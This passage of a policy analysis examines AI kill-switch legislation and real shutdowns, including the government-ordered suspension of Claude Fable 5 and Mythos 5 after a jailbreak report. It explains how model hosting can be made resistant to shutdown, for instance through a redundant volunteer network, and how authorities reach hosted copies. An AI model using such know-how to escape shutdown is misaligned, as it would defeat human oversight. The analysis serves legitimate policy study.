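Having a switch doesn't make a company report why it used it. Harbour could stop Tern within a minute and tell nobody why, and a competitor would keep selling a model with the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues recommend sharing incident details with other developers for this reason. H.R. 9917 only partly follows this recommendation, since companies would report to DHS but the bill doesn't require the department to warn anyone else in the industry.

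Under the redundancy argument, only the power to order a shutdown is new. Some people reply that the government already has the tools it needs, and point to the export-control directive that led to the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Lieu draws the opposite lesson, saying that Washington had to improvise with a trade law not designed for AI emergencies and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". With a dedicated power, companies would at least know in advance who can give an order and how to appeal. Whether the government can be trusted with that power is a separate question, and Thierer calls it "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused.

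Thierer also thinks it very unlikely that the government could immediately use the bill against a computer intrusion. He is probably right about any emergency as fast as Knight's failure. DHS would have had 45 minutes to learn of the problem, decide that it met the legal definition of an incident, consult two other officials and send an order. A company has to handle that kind of emergency itself. A government order is more useful when a danger lasts for days and the company knows about it but keeps the model running.

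## Infrastructure designed so that it cannot be torn down

A shutdown order works only if it goes to someone who can stop the model. Some engineers design systems so that no such person exists, or at least none that an outsider can reach. Some people conclude that kill-switch laws are futile against these systems.

The case for this view starts with legitimate reasons to take away somebody's power to stop or delete something. Banks keep records that a dishonest employee can't erase. Armies don't want a supplier to be able to switch off their software during a battle. Dissidents want to publish where their government can't take the page down. Engineers can protect a model with the methods they use in these cases, because its weights are only a file. An air-gapped model can't receive a remote command. A program on a public blockchain can keep working after everyone who wrote it has lost control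 of it, and in 2024 a US appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't sanction programs of this kind. A kill-switch law would therefore bind companies that openly sell hosted models but miss the people it most needs to reach, who would run their models elsewhere.

This argument is right that an order to the developer can fail, but somebody may still be able to stop the model. A running model needs machines, electricity and usually a network connection, and somebody controls each of these.

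### Files that nobody can delete

Ordinary cloud companies already sell storage that resists deletion. Amazon's storage service, S3, has a feature called Object Lock, which keeps a file unchanged until a date the customer chooses. In its stricter mode, not even the account's owner can overwrite or delete the file before that date. Engineers call this write-once storage. It suits brokers, whose regulators require records that nobody can quietly alter, and companies that want backups an intruder can't destroy.

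The lock is not absolute. According to Amazon's documentation, a customer can get rid of such a file early by closing the entire account.

Suppose Harbour puts Tern's weights under a ten-year lock that prevents their deletion. On Friday night its engineers set the target number of copies to zero, and Tern stops. The weights are still in storage, but Tern can't answer claim letters unless someone loads them onto accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, and Harbour can withdraw the permission to read them. The lock doesn't prevent Harbour from stopping Tern in any way other than deletion. It would even help Harbour comply with H.R. 9917's duty to preserve the weights after an order.

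If a court ordered Harbour to destroy the weights, as California's courts could have done under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, a lock would force Harbour to close the account or wait for the lock to expire. The lock would also leave the weights exposed to theft for longer.

Cloud companies offer a weaker protection for machines. A Google Cloud customer can set a machine to reject deletion commands, which prevents accidental deletion. The customer can turn this setting off at any time, and can stop the machine without changing it. Automatic restart doesn't prevent a shutdown either once an engineer lowers the target number of running instances. None of these features can keep inference running if the account's administrators want to stop it, and the cloud company can always cut off the account.

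### Claude inside the Pentagon's networks

Harbour has much less control if it gives a copy of Tern to a customer whose network it can't enter. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) produced unusually good evidence about this, because the two sides went to court over whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation.

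US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which let the department exclude its products. His under secretary, Emil Michael, warned in a memo that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

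The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic replied in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it can influence the models only before they go into operation. It said it has no access to models in the department's secure systems, cannot see how the department uses them and has no technical means to alter or disable them. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summarised the filing as a statement that Claude has no "kill switch" in classified settings.

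A second court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, described the technical details in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's role ends when it provides the model to the department or to a defence contractor. The model is then static, so Anthropic can't push an update to it, as a software company would, and has to train a new model to replace it. Cloud companies and the department test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. A monitoring tool inside the system gives risk scores to users' prompts, but the tool can't intervene and Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce the contractual ban on autonomous weapons.

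These facts came from Anthropic, and the judge accepted them because the government didn't dispute them, not because anyone had inspected the systems for her. They are still fairly strong evidence, because the government runs those networks and had good reason to look for a back door. It offered no evidence of one, and by August it had backed away from the claim.

Anthropic still has some influence, because it can train a model to refuse certain tasks before handing it over and can decline to supply the next version. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, according to a passage of the ruling reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Withholding an update puts pressure on a customer that wants the best model, but the customer can keep running the old one.

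The department itself can stop its copies. Other agencies likewise needed no help from Anthropic to block its technology after President Trump told the whole government on February 27 to stop using it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that the Office of Personnel Management announced the same day that it had blocked access, and that Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security's leadership told staff to set up firewall blocks.

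The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude. It was apparently able to do so sooner but had come to depend on the model, and Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. An air gap leaves the customer, rather than the developer, able to shut a model down, and the customer may have strong reasons not to.

### Europe's search for a cloud without a foreign switch

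Unlike the Pentagon, which worried about a company, European governments worry about the US government, because most of them use American cloud companies that have to obey its orders.

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission presented measures meant to reduce this dependence, including two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), according to *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (European Commission, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch," according to *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (Brussels Signal, 2026). The Commission estimated that the EU relied on providers from outside the bloc for more than 80 percent of its digital products and services.

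CADA would sort cloud and AI services for public bodies into four levels. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* lists what a provider would have to show at each:

1. Its infrastructure is in the EU.
2. It is independent of countries outside the EU.
3. It meets criteria for EU ownership, control and staff.
4. It has full control over a transparent supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU.

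Public authorities would have to assess how much they depend on foreign firms and match each system to a suitable level, according to The Next Web's *Europe wants to make sure no one has a kill switch*. The law firm Freshfields describes the levels as conditions for selling to EU institutions and public sector bodies, so they would not restrict what a private insurer could buy.

Brussels Signal expects the top two levels to exclude American firms in effect, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that these firms hold anywhere in the world. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, objects that Virkkunen conflates this power to demand data with the power to switch off a service. Washington gets data through the CLOUD Act and surveillance law, but it cuts customers off through sanctions and export controls. Strong encryption is the best defence against data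 demands, but it does not protect customers from being cut off.

After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected this statement, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the whole service.

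American cloud companies have responded with sovereign clouds. EU residents operate Amazon's version. Microsoft has promised to challenge any order to suspend its European operations, and it keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop serving them. Google sells a version that can run without an outside connection. Chavez concludes that these measures can't prevent a cutoff, because a sanctions order overrides a contract, but that they can slow one down, make it harder to hide and give a European partner grounds to contest it.

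A change of owner wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because a European company may still run American chips, software and models. How much this matters depends on where the weights are, and a company could call its service sovereign without holding them. Suppose a French cloud company has its own copy of Tern, and Washington forbids Harbour to serve Europe. The French company would get no new versions and might lose the right to use its existing one, but its copy wouldn't stop by itself, just as the Pentagon's copies of Claude wouldn't. If the French company only forwards requests to Harbour's machines in Texas, its customers would lose Tern as soon as Harbour closed the gateway.

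Independence also has drawbacks. The defence think tank RUSI warns in *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* that companies shielded from global competition may become uncompetitive. A hospital that moved to a weaker local model to avoid a possible cutoff would have to work with that weaker model every day, even if the cutoff never came.

Virkkunen's "nobody" is too strong, because the local company that runs a sovereign cloud can turn it off, and the Commission already has its own power to stop AI models under Article 93 of the AI Act. If the package worked, it would remove only the ability to turn the cloud off from abroad.

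### One authority's requirement is another's risk

H.R. 9917 would require Harbour to keep the means of stopping Tern. A European ministry that buys Tern for a sovereign cloud wants a guarantee that no American company can stop it. Harbour can't both comply with the bill and give the ministry that guarantee if the bill's requirement applies wherever Tern runs.

A similar conflict exists inside the US government. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon and upheld Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. He had made it under a different law from the one in the California case, and this law covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions made no difference. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that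 the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might do it again to block work the Pentagon considered necessary, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The ruling matters for kill switches because its reasoning might extend to them. It is based on a supplier's potential to deny, disrupt or limit functions the government needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests the government could now treat a software company as a risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. The case didn't decide this, since it concerned refusals Anthropic had trained into the model, not a remote switch. But if that reading is right, a developer that satisfied Homeland Security by building a switch that reaches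 into the Pentagon's networks would give the Pentagon a reason to stop buying from it.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law should be limited to deceptive or subversive conduct. Under her reading, it would probably not cover an openly disclosed shutdown function. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

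Congress could avoid much of the conflict by putting the duty on whoever runs each copy. Harbour would have to be able to stop the copies on its own machines, and the Pentagon would have to be able to stop the ones on its own. This seems the sensible rule, since it matches what each of them can do. But if a customer were misusing Tern, only that customer would be able to stop the copies it runs.

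Chavez suggests that Washington keep its power to cut off European allies but bind itself to using it only for listed reasons, normally after a warning, and only once lesser steps have failed. He cites GPS as a partial precedent. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007, to earn trust, it promised to build its future satellites without the ability to do so. Chavez notes that this is still far from a promise about cloud and AI services.

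### The Tornado Cash ruling

Public blockchains are designed to run without an administrator, unlike the systems described so far. A blockchain is a record that thousands of computers maintain together under common rules. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, can also store small programs, called smart contracts, which run whenever a user sends them a valid request. A program's developer can give up the power to change it, and the network's computers will then keep running it as written.

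The best-known example is Tornado Cash, which mixes cryptocurrency deposits from many users so that outsiders can't easily tell whose money comes out. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up control of its core programs. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use Tornado Cash, and six users sued.

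In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit sided with the users. The Treasury had relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The court reasoned in roughly these steps:

1. The law applies only to property.
2. Property is something that a person can own, and an owner can keep other people from using it.
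3. Nobody can keep anyone from using the unalterable programs, including the people who wrote them.
4. The programs are therefore not property, and the Treasury can't block them under this law.

The court also rejected the Treasury's fallback argument that the programs were contracts or services. It acknowledged that criminals would go on using them and said updating the law was a job for Congress.

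This case is fair evidence for the view that some infrastructure is beyond the law's reach. The judges accepted that the programs had no controller and observed that they had remained available to anyone with an internet connection while the sanctions were in force. A new statute could ban their use but couldn't give anyone the power to switch them off.

However, the ruling only interprets one sanctions law and creates no right to run unstoppable software. It also did not protect the developers from prosecution. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Companies also controlled the services around the programs and could restrict them. After the sanctions, GitHub temporarily took down the project's code pages, and Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, froze its coins held at the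 sanctioned addresses. Tornado Cash kept running but became harder to use.

Such a program can still be changed if most of the people running the network agree. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in an investment fund on Ethereum and took about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency. Most of the people running the network agreed to install new software that moved the money back, but a minority refused and kept the old record going as a separate currency. A government in a hurry would still find it very hard to persuade most of such a large, scattered group.

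### What a blockchain can run

Tornado Cash is a tiny program. The computers that check Ethereum's record each repeat every step a program takes. This lets them agree on the result without trusting each other, but it also makes large calculations prohibitively expensive. In 2016 Ethereum adopted a limit of about 24 kilobytes for each program. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes up 1.05 trillion bytes at one byte each, so storing the weights alone would require more than 40 million programs.

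Projects that combine AI with blockchains run the model on ordinary computers that somebody owns. They use the blockchain for payments and records, so the market is the part that cannot be altered.

On Akash, one of these markets, owners of data centres or single machines rent them out to people who want to run software, including AI models. Another, Chutes, pays machine owners through a blockchain network called Bittensor, and in 2025 it served large open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Petals, a research project that began in 2022, splits a model among volunteers' computers instead of using a market. Each computer does part of the calculation, and Petals supports models as large as the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

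All of these are open-weight models, which is hard to avoid because running a model on strangers' machines requires giving them its weights. The developers of Claude and ChatGPT don't do that. A network could forward requests for a closed model to its developer, but the developer could end the service by cancelling the network's API key. A closed model would most plausibly end up running on such a network if its developer published the weights or someone stole them.

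### How much hardware a large model needs

Memory limits who can host a large model. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit into the memory of its accelerators. For the model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the calculation is short:

- 1.05 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1,050 GB
- 1,050 GB ÷ 80 GB per accelerator = 13.1, so at least 14 accelerators

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is about this size. The weights alone need at least 14 accelerators, and the model needs more memory for the text of each conversation it is handling. Such accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so an operator would probably use two servers, with 16 accelerators and 1,280 GB in total. That leaves 230 GB for the conversations.

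Developers can store each parameter in more or fewer bytes. Fewer bytes save memory, usually at some cost in quality.

| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | 80 GB accelerators needed | 24 GB gaming cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,100 GB | 27 | 88 |
| 1 | 1,050 GB | 14 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 525 GB | 7 | 22 |

A hobbyist with one gaming computer can't run this model at any reasonable speed, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, 16 of them cost about $35,000 a month, which is a lot for a person but very little for an organisation. Newer accelerators have more memory, so the number of machines needed to run the model will keep falling.

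Volunteers could pool their gaming cards, as on Petals, but there are two problems. The first is speed. If 44 volunteers each hold one slice of the model, each fragment of a word has to pass through all 44 computers before the model can start on the next one. If each hop across the internet takes a twentieth of a second, a fragment takes 2.2 seconds, and a summary of 200 fragments takes more than seven minutes. That would be tolerable for some purposes, but far too slow for an agent that has to take hundreds of steps.

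The second problem is reliability. If each volunteer's computer is online 95 percent of the time, and they go offline independently, all 44 are online together only about 10 percent of the time. Spare copies fix this. With three volunteers for every slice, or 132 in total, at least one holder of each slice is online more than 99 percent of the time. The network would be slow but very hard to take down, since an authority would have to find all three holders of some slice. This is probably the best technical support for the view that a large model could become unstoppable. However, the network needs 132 people with expensive cards who are willing to leave them running for others, and it is far less attractive than renting two servers.

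Most operators will presumably rent the servers. They then depend on a data centre that knows which customer is paying for them.

### Why a duty on the developer doesn't reach the copies

Suppose Harbour publishes Tern's weights, and ten thousand people download them. A month later, somebody finds the dangerous fault. Harbour can stop its own copies, but it has no connection to the others and doesn't know who holds most of them, because people can pass the file on without telling Harbour. It could announce a recall but would have to rely on people to comply.

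Harbour couldn't have solved this by building in a switch, because whoever has the file also chooses the software that runs it. Anthropic also can't reach the Pentagon's copies of Claude after handing them over, but it knows who holds them, and a court can summon the Pentagon.

A law that required developers to be able to stop every copy would therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights, as Fei-Fei Li feared SB 1047 would. The alternative is to cover only the copies a developer controls, as the final version of that bill did, which leaves out the published ones. California's 2026 report acknowledges that copies on independent servers would be hard to disable. Rewording the developer's duty can't avoid this choice, but legislators can put a separate duty on companies that host models for others, whoever trained the model. H.R. 9917 would do this for the few companies that earn enough from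 hosting.

How hard a model is to shut down depends heavily on its size. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at half a byte each takes up 4 GB and runs on an ordinary laptop. No government could find and stop every copy of a popular model that small. A kill-switch mandate is easier to enforce for the largest models, because they need equipment that few people own.

### Machines, power, networks and payment

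An authority that wants to stop a copy on somebody else's machine has four places to start.

The surest way to shut down a hosted model is to shut down the machine it runs on. If the operator rents the machine, the cloud company can switch it off without the operator's consent, and so can the owner of hardware rented through a blockchain market. If the operator owns the machine, the police need an address and a warrant to shut it down. Both approaches require cooperation from the country where the machine is.

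Cutting the power works on a known site, but electricity use is a poor way to find an unknown one. Two servers with eight accelerators each can draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as roughly 16 average American homes. That load would stand out in an apartment but look normal in an office building or a small factory. A cluster that trains such a model uses thousands of times as much power, which is too much to hide. Shutting down a site with its own generator would require another method.

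Network access matters if the model serves outsiders or acts as an agent. An internet provider can disconnect a building, and the company that registered a website's name can suspend that name. Users may find another address, as they did with Tornado Cash, but each change of address loses some users. Disconnection doesn't affect an air-gapped copy, which runs without a network connection. Such a copy is less dangerous to outsiders, though, because it can't reach their computers.

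Payment is the slowest of the four. Card companies can refuse a hosting service's customers, and the issuers of some digital currencies can freeze coins, as Circle did. A volunteer network may not need payment, but people who rent out hardware for a living do, and many would probably leave a market where they could no longer earn money they could spend.

All four take longer than setting a target number to zero, and they require somebody to find the copy first. They also work on only one copy at a time. If ten hosts in six countries run Tern's published weights, a government has to deal with all ten under six legal systems, and an eleventh host can start running them in the meantime.

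## The government-ordered shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer of its two newest models because the US Commerce Department had forbidden it to serve foreigners without a licence. No kill-switch law was in force. One customer happened to time the shutdown, which is probably the best test so far of whether a government can have a hosted model stopped.

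Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

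Customers could get Fable 5 from Anthropic or through Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and AWS. AWS offered it through both Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock (AWS, 2026). Anthropic needed Amazon's help to withdraw it from Bedrock.

### Four hours and 38 minutes

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. At 8:50 pm, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had suspended both models, as a copy in Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) shows.

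Some customers could still use Fable 5 at that point. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, still had access at 9:01 pm on Anthropic's website and in its coding tool. He had a script send "hi" to the model through the API about once a minute. The 36th request succeeded just before 9:58 pm, and the 37th, at 9:59, returned the same 404 error as a request to an ordinarily retired model, with a suggestion to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

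The shutdown therefore took 4 hours and 38 minutes for Willison, and other customers may have lost access earlier or later. Anyone relying on the status page would have thought he lost access more than an hour before he did. An outside inspector would need to run tests like his on many accounts.

In the invented example, Harbour took only 44 minutes to stop Tern, but that count began after its managers had decided to do so. Anthropic first had to read the letter, work out what it required and decide how to comply. These steps probably took up most of Anthropic's time, since an operator can usually close a gateway within minutes.

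The government gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ legal basis for ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models*. If that period started when the letter arrived, it ended by 6:51 pm, and Willison could still use the model for about three hours afterward. A company that had rehearsed a shutdown might have met the deadline.

### Clouds and other middlemen

At 9:26 pm, AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to the notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The notice doesn't give the time the last copy on Bedrock stopped responding.

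Anthropic later listed Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry among the platforms where it had to restore access, so access had ended there too. How quickly Google and Microsoft acted is less clear.

Other companies had built Fable 5 into their own products. GitHub (2026) suspended it in its coding assistant, Copilot, on June 12 and kept the other Claude models available. The web-hosting company Vercel did the same on its AI Gateway, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told customers it didn't know if or when the model would return.

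Netlify, which runs a similar gateway, posted a notice at 4:25 the next morning that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). That was more than six hours after Willison lost access. A company that only forwards requests doesn't have to do anything for a shutdown to work, because the requests fail at the other end, but a cloud that runs its own copies has to turn them off.

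### What Anthropic probably kept running

Anthropic barred all its customers, but it almost certainly didn't stop all inference. During the suspension, it trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and measured how well it worked. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, also tested the new safeguards. Both kinds of testing would be hard to do without getting answers from the model.

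The order did not prevent this, because it restricted only foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) warned that a control on the weights could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The June shutdown is therefore strong evidence that a developer can cut off its customers when ordered to, but weaker evidence that it can stop every copy of a model, an ability H.R. 9917 would require. A model that was attacking other computers from inside the company might well have kept running under an order like Lutnick's.

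### How a ban on foreigners cut off Americans

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The export rules define a foreign person roughly as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*).

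Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking connections from abroad. A French engineer in Boston on a temporary work visa, for example, would still count as foreign. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone.

This explanation suited Anthropic, because a global shutdown made the order look excessive, but the difficulty is real. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that people also reach models indirectly, through their employers' internal tools and through agents. An insurer's claims program, for example, may use one API key for the whole company. The model's provider then can't tell which employee, if any, made each request.

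Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose 100 people share a company's account, and each of them independently has a 2 percent chance of being a foreign person:

- chance that none of the 100 is a foreign person: 0.98^100 ≈ 13 percent
- chance that at least one is: 100 − 13 = 87 percent

A provider that could see only accounts would have to cut off about 87 percent of such companies, even though 98 percent of their staff were allowed to use the model. Otherwise it would have to rely on each company to keep its foreign employees out, which takes time to arrange.

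Anthropic could easily restrict access by model. Its other models kept working throughout, and Microsoft made Claude generally available on Foundry on June 29, as Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic could also restrict access by organisation, so it could follow that rule by checking which organisation held an account.

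The shutdown was broad because the government chose a criterion that operators don't record. An agency that wanted a narrower effect could specify models, accounts or organisations in its orders. H.R. 9917 would help a little by requiring companies to be able to suspend an account or a user, but they would still have to find out who was behind each account.

### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides trace the order to researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a reseller of its models. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

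Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI official. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He considered the jailbreak serious enough to help make a cyberweapon work and described the export control as a last resort. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Lutnick's letter raised the risk of military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia exploiting the models.

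Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor, already known weaknesses. It later found in tests that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same weaknesses. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, Anthropic also denies that the government genuinely sought its cooperation. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity.

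Anthropic's evidence is more specific than the government's public case, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose which expert to consult. Even if its findings are right, they may not settle the argument. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two reasons to restrict a model. A government may care only about what a model adds to the abilities adversaries already have, in which case Anthropic's evidence that GPT-5.5 found the same weaknesses is a strong defence. Or it may restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other available models share it, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. In that case, the comparison with GPT-5.5 hardly matters.

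The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter, but both accounts imply that Anthropic would have kept selling Fable 5 if the letter hadn't been sent. Anthropic wrote that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't be cause to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Whether or not it was justified, the order caused the shutdown. A legal duty only to be able to shut the model down would have changed nothing, because Anthropic already could and saw no good reason to do so.

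### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter rather than a formal shutdown order. Such a letter tells one company, usually in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig calls the Lutnick letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

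The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, including citizens of close allies. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The main legal dispute is about what counts as an export. Exports include sending controlled technology abroad and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States, which the rules call a "deemed export". Giving a foreign employee a copy of Fable 5's weights would probably qualify, because the weights are the technology. An ordinary customer sends a prompt and gets an answer back, but never receives the weights.

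There are two main arguments that remote use might still count:

- **The answers may be technology.** The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks could qualify. Harvard Law Review's essay objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and named no particular kind of answer.
- **Customers may extract the model's abilities.** Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares it to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. That is also possible with effort, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as a deemed export.

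Critics can also point to the bureau's past positions. In 2016 it said that potential access to a technology doesn't amount to releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those rules to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover remote use, though he considers the overall legal framework for the order at least plausible.

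The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary customers, but Anthropic complied without making the government prove its case. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the government lifted it. The 1977 sanctions law that the Treasury used against Tornado Cash would not clearly have given the government a stronger legal case, because it exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

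Export law is therefore an awkward kill switch for AI models. It applies most clearly when a developer sends weights to somebody else, but the developer can't switch off a copy it has given away. When the weights stay on the developer's machines, the developer can stop the model, but it is doubtful that giving customers access to it counts as an export.

A law written for hosted models could remove this doubt, but H.R. 9917 probably wouldn't have authorised the June order. None of the bill's four kinds of incident clearly covers bypassing a model's safeguards in a test. The bill would also have required consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, whereas, according to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS told Congress that Lutnick's letter had no interagency review and needed none.

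### The return of the two models

The approved organisations could use Mythos 5 again after Lutnick's letter of June 26. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and on July 1 Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to customers worldwide, a little over 18 days after Willison's script received its error.

Vercel and Amazon Bedrock customers regained access to Claude Fable 5 the same day. The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod confirmed this for Bedrock by running its own tests, described in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry customers regained access soon after, according to *Fable’s return and fallout*.

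The weights apparently hadn't changed. Vercel's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026), described the same model with updated classifiers. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and within days some users complained that the model had become worse.

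A classifier was a much narrower remedy than a shutdown, but it took about two weeks to build and test. Suspending the model in the meantime made sense if the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks said. If Anthropic was right, it could have kept selling the model while it trained the classifier.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic doesn't describe these promises as conditions for lifting the controls. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of June 26 mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", so the promises probably helped. The power to keep a model offline gave the government bargaining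 power over matters beyond one jailbreak.

### Other withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew a model just as abruptly in 2025 for commercial reasons. On August 7, it launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were attached to GPT-4o and complained. The next day OpenAI said it would bring the model back for paying subscribers, and did so within days. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o only from ChatGPT, and other companies' programs could still use it through the API the whole time.

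Planned withdrawals are much slower. On June 18, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) gave Copilot users 11 days to move to a newer model. At the end of July, GitHub (2026) gave them about a month's notice for six more models. Fable 5 was supposed to stay on Bedrock for at least a year, until June 9, 2027, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*.

| Withdrawal | Ordered or announced | Took effect | Time between |
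|---|---|---|---|
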